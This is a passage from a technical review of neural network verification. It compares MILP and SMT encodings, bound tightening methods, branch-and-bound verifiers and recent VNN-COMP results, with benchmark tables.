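Interval arithmetic made little difference. Of the 12 queries that CPLEX solved with both of the first two encodings, it was faster with the interval constants on two, slower on seven and equally fast on three. This is probably because presolve can work out the same ranges from the input limits. If so, computed bounds help only when they are tighter than the solver's own.

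With the third encoding, CPLEX completed five proofs that had timed out with the other two, four of them in about two minutes or less. It was also 4 to 14 times faster on the five harder proofs that it had already completed with M = 10,000. But every counterexample took longer to find, and in one case the time rose from 0.3 seconds to more than five minutes. Computing the bounds takes time, and a solver may not need them to find a single suitable input.

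Cheng and colleagues describe the overall gain as about two orders of magnitude. Their measurements for single queries are consistent with that but don't establish it, because the largest ratios involve runs that CPLEX never finished. The third encoding also changed the branching order, so tighter constants may not account for the whole gain. They were probably the main factor, though, since Cheng and colleagues say the more difficult queries required the small MILPs.

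They also say that these small MILPs give valid bounds only when the solver finishes them. Tjeng and colleagues correctly disagree, because branch-and-bound always has a proven upper bound on the maximum, which falls as the search continues. One can stop early and use the current bound, which is valid even if it is loose.

### Tightening only where it helps

Tjeng and colleagues posted the first version of their verifier in 2017 and published it at a conference in 2019. It builds a MILP for Gurobi, but it first computes limits for every neuron with a method they call progressive bounds tightening. The idea is that narrowing a neuron's range further is pointless once its phase is certain. For each ReLU, the verifier does the following:

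1. It finds the upper limit with interval arithmetic. If this is 0 or less, the neuron is inactive and the verifier moves on.
2. It finds the lower limit in the same way. If this is 0 or more, the neuron is active and the verifier moves on.
3. If the phase is still open, it repeats both steps with linear programs, which are slower but give tighter limits.
4. If the phase is open even then, it gives the neuron a 0/1 variable and uses the best limits found.

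Suppose the ten-block network has a second layer, and three of its neurons take the output g of one block and subtract a constant. The true maximum of g is 2, so all three are inactive.

| Pre-activation | Upper limit from intervals | Upper limit from a linear program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| g − 4.5 | −0.5 | not needed | inactive, no switch |
| g − 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | inactive, no switch |
| g − 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | needs a switch |

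Interval arithmetic is enough to show that the first neuron needs no switch, and a linear program shows the same for the second. The third neuron never becomes active, but it still gets a switch because the triangle relaxations allow g to reach 3.

The verifier also computes the limits l and u only for the inputs that the query covers, such as images close to the original, instead of for all possible images. It keeps l and u separate instead of using one M for both, so the triangle stays thin when either limit is close to 0.

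Tjeng and colleagues then removed one idea at a time. They tested on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. They gave Gurobi 20 minutes per image to solve the main MILP.

| Version | Time to compute limits | Time to solve the MILP | Mean nodes explored | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ideas | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
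| Limits for all possible images | 1.49 s, plus about an hour once | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One M for both limits | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The solver, network and images were the same throughout, so the encoding accounts for the whole difference. Using one M for both limits made the average query about 1,300 times slower. Most of the extra time went into computing the limits rather than solving the MILP. Tjeng and colleagues don't explain why, but loose limits in the early layers make more of the later neurons look unstable, and each unstable neuron needs its own linear programs.

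Progressive tightening itself only halved the total time and left the number of nodes unchanged, as expected of a method that skips only unnecessary work.

Tjeng and colleagues also ran their full method with two open-source solvers. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds with Gurobi to 19 with Cbc and 36 with GLPK, and GLPK left almost 4% of the images undecided. A better solver helped, but on this network the encoding mattered much more. GLPK with good bounds was far faster than Gurobi with one M, which took over an hour on average, though the two had similar timeout rates.

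### Why 100,000 ReLUs could be easier than 500

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 107,496 ReLUs. The SMT benchmarks of 2012 had networks of up to 20 hidden neurons, so this looks like an enormous advance. It is less dramatic when one counts the neurons that needed a switch:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time | Images undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network for small colour photos | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.31% |
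| Large convolutional digit classifier | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional digit classifier | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Same layout, different training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3% |
| Digit classifier with one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |

The network with 500 ReLUs was by far the hardest to verify. In the residual network, by contrast, more than 98% of the ReLUs were stable for a typical image. But the residual network still had more unstable ReLUs than any other network, so their number doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Difficulty also depends on how many wrong answers the verifier has to rule out. A classifier with ten classes has nine possible wrong answers, and the verifier can drop a class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. It dropped about seven classes per image for the residual network, but none for the network with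 500 ReLUs.

All five networks were trained to be robust to small changes in their input, which also tends to make neurons stable near the training images. The three easiest networks came from a method that uses linear programming bounds during training. The residual network trained this way misclassified 73% of unaltered photos. There is nothing to prove about those photos, so the 0.31% of all photos left undecided amounts to about 1.1% of the photos the network classified correctly.

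The size of the input region also matters. Tjeng and colleagues varied the permitted change per pixel for the small digit classifier, which had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1. The number of unstable neurons rose sharply once the permitted change exceeded 0.102. Their results therefore provide little evidence about queries that cover a large part of a network's input space.

A controller that acts over several time steps raises the same problem as the cart-pole study, because the bounds can get looser with each step. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) compares ways of tightening the bounds for such controllers before building the MILP.

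On the small digit classifier, Gurobi needed no branching for over 95% of the images, and computing the bounds took 98% of the total time. Good bounds therefore mostly replaced the solver's search in that experiment, rather than speeding it up.

Tjeng and colleagues also report that their verifier is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful change to an image. The comparison is less controlled than their other tests, because they took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper instead of running Reluplex themselves. It also used very small networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons.

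### Gurobi against the specialised verifiers

The strongest counterevidence is that good initial bounds did not let Gurobi overtake Reluplex on the aircraft networks, where Gurobi had done badly in 2017. Bunel and colleagues built a Gurobi-based verifier called MIPplanet, which uses the standard big-M encoding with bounds from Planet's linear programs. They tested it on 188 properties of these networks, with a two-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved 149, more than MIPplanet or any other existing method in the test.

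Gurobi's speed still depended on the bounds. It became much slower on the aircraft networks when Bunel and colleagues replaced Planet's bounds with bounds from interval arithmetic. Using one M for both the lower and upper bounds also slowed it, but by less than in Tjeng and colleagues' ablation.

They also found a remedy for the false counterexamples that large constants can cause. They had Gurobi minimise the output and stop when it found a clearly negative value, instead of accepting any solution with an output of zero or less. Of their four Gurobi variants, this was the only one to answer all 500 of Ehlers's collision queries correctly. The others sometimes stopped at a supposed solution with an output of exactly zero, which the real network couldn't produce.

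Bunel and colleagues' own method, BaBSB, performed best on the aircraft networks, solving 185 of the 188 properties within one hour. It splits the input region instead of the neurons' phases, and recomputes every neuron's bounds with linear programs after each split. A general MILP solver also tightens some bounds as it branches, but it doesn't rebuild the whole encoding at each step.

Suppose the verifier splits the input region of one block in the ten-block network at x1 = 0. With the original triangles, the block's bound is 2 in the lower half and 3 in the upper half. Rebuilding the triangles with new limits for each half lowers the bounds to 4/3 and 8/3, which are still above the true maxima of 1 and 2.

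Rebuilding takes a lot of time, as Bunel and colleagues measured on 20 of the aircraft properties:

| Method | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s |
| MIPplanet (Gurobi) | 0.017 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |

MIPplanet processed about 100 subproblems in the time BaBSB took for one, but BaBSB needed far fewer. On the aircraft networks, BaBSB was faster overall. These networks have only five inputs, so a few splits shrink the input region quickly, and with 300 ReLUs the linear programs are small.

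Bunel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rebuilding the triangles from that of better splits. Another of their methods splits on phases and uses the same triangles as Planet, but rebuilds them each time it splits. It did much better than Planet, which they attribute to the better bounds. However, the method also used Gurobi for its linear programs, while Planet used the slower GLPK, and it sampled random inputs to find counterexamples, which Planet didn't do. The comparison therefore supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

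The order changed on larger networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), an extended version of the same study, adds two convolutional digit classifiers, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. Solving one linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and over 2 seconds on the larger, so solving two linear programs for every neuron was no longer practical. MIPplanet had to use looser bounds that were quick to calculate.

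Even so, MIPplanet did far better than the older specialised tools. Reluplex and Planet timed out on every query that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. This test favours MIPplanet because the researchers chose queries it could solve, but it is still striking that both rivals failed on all of them. The method that recomputed every bound with linear programs also solved none of these queries, because it spent all its time computing the bounds, which were the tightest of any method.

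A new method called BaBSR did best overall. It estimates, in one pass through the network, how much splitting on each neuron would improve the bound, then splits on the neuron with the largest estimate. BaBSR and MIPplanet started from the same limits. BaBSR clearly won on the larger network and on the smaller network's easy queries, but MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the smaller network's hardest queries. The researchers suspect that BaBSR's rough estimates become unreliable after many splits.

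MIPplanet also clearly performed best on a set of 81 small artificial networks whose neurons are closely related. Splitting on one neuron in these networks changes the ranges of many others, and BaBSR's estimates do not account for these changes. So Gurobi's general-purpose search was still competitive in 2019 on small enough networks.

Results with good bounds also varied between MILP implementations. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) ran MIPplanet and Tjeng and colleagues' verifier on 100 queries for a colour-image classifier, allowing an hour for each. MIPplanet averaged 1,732 seconds and the other verifier 2,737, and MIPplanet was faster on 78 of the queries. Both averages are far above the 3.5 seconds that Tjeng and colleagues reported for their small digit classifier.

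### Is there a similar recovery for SMT solvers?

There is much less evidence about SMT solvers. Ehlers's collision test shows that computed bounds can help Yices considerably, but it covers one solver and one small network. Z3 did much worse than Yices on the same queries, and Ehlers left it out of the published comparison.

Newer SMT solvers handled most of the ReLU queries in the 2023 test on electric-motor networks. But those networks had at most 64 neurons, while Tjeng and colleagues' largest network had over 100,000.

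Triangle inequalities also help an SMT solver less than they could, because the ones a user adds beforehand stay fixed throughout the search. When the SAT solver picks a phase for one neuron, the ranges of other neurons may shrink, which would allow tighter triangles, but general SMT solvers aren't designed to recompute them. The more successful SMT-based tools for neural networks have therefore kept the overall design and replaced the part that checks the arithmetic.

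### General solvers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results, which the organisers presented in July 2026. They rank 13 tools, and none of these is an off-the-shelf SMT or MILP solver. The top places, with those of the year before from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, were:

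| Tool | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 | Outside solver or software licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Gurobi |
| Vibecheck | 2 | – | none |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | its own licence |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | Gurobi |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | MATLAB |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, gets most of its bounds without solving linear programs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with one straight line above it and another below it, then passes the resulting expressions through the network. In the ten-block example, it replaces each h with its upper limit, z/2 + 1. The sum is 20 plus the ten x1 values, so y ≤ 30. A MILP solver gets the same bound from its first linear program. In deeper networks, the bound depends on the choice of lines, so α,β-CROWN adjusts them step by step to improve it.

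This kind of calculation consists mostly of matrix operations, which run quickly on graphics processors (GPUs). The 2019 branch-and-bound study had suggested using GPUs to compute tighter bounds faster. In 2026, the eight highest-ranked tools all ran on machines with a GPU.

Some of these tools still use general solvers. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN switches to a MILP formulation for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds with its own method. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier also computes bounds before calling a MILP solver, but its method is slower. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) calls the MILP formulation the root of many verification algorithms. Even verifiers that never call a MILP solver usually branch on the same phases and use the same relaxation.

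The SMT design is also still in use in NeuralSAT, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as an implementation of DPLL(T) with clause learning. Its theory solver, however, works with approximations of the network, and it uses Gurobi for linear programs. NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition, so DPLL(T) itself can't have prevented the early SMT solvers from scaling.

A current version of Gurobi can still fail when given a network without further help, as it did on the 125-neuron minimisation problems in the 2026 experiments on training penalties.

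The competition's rules also cover false counterexamples. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 rules are stricter. A counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through the network themselves. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool that claims a proof. A MILP encoding with very large constants would be risky under these rules.

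Much of the recent work aims to reduce the number of splits. In 2025, for example, Swisa and Katz introduced a learned splitting rule for Marabou. That year, the α,β-CROWN team added a method that tightens the bounds inside the network during the search and discards parts of the input region that can't contain a counterexample. In a report included by Kaulen and colleagues, the team says the method cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

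A tool's place in the competition doesn't show which of its parts made it succeed, because the entrants differ in their bounds, splitting rules, hardware and amount of tuning. The winner also isn't best at everything. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that leading verifiers strongly complement each other. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other couldn't.
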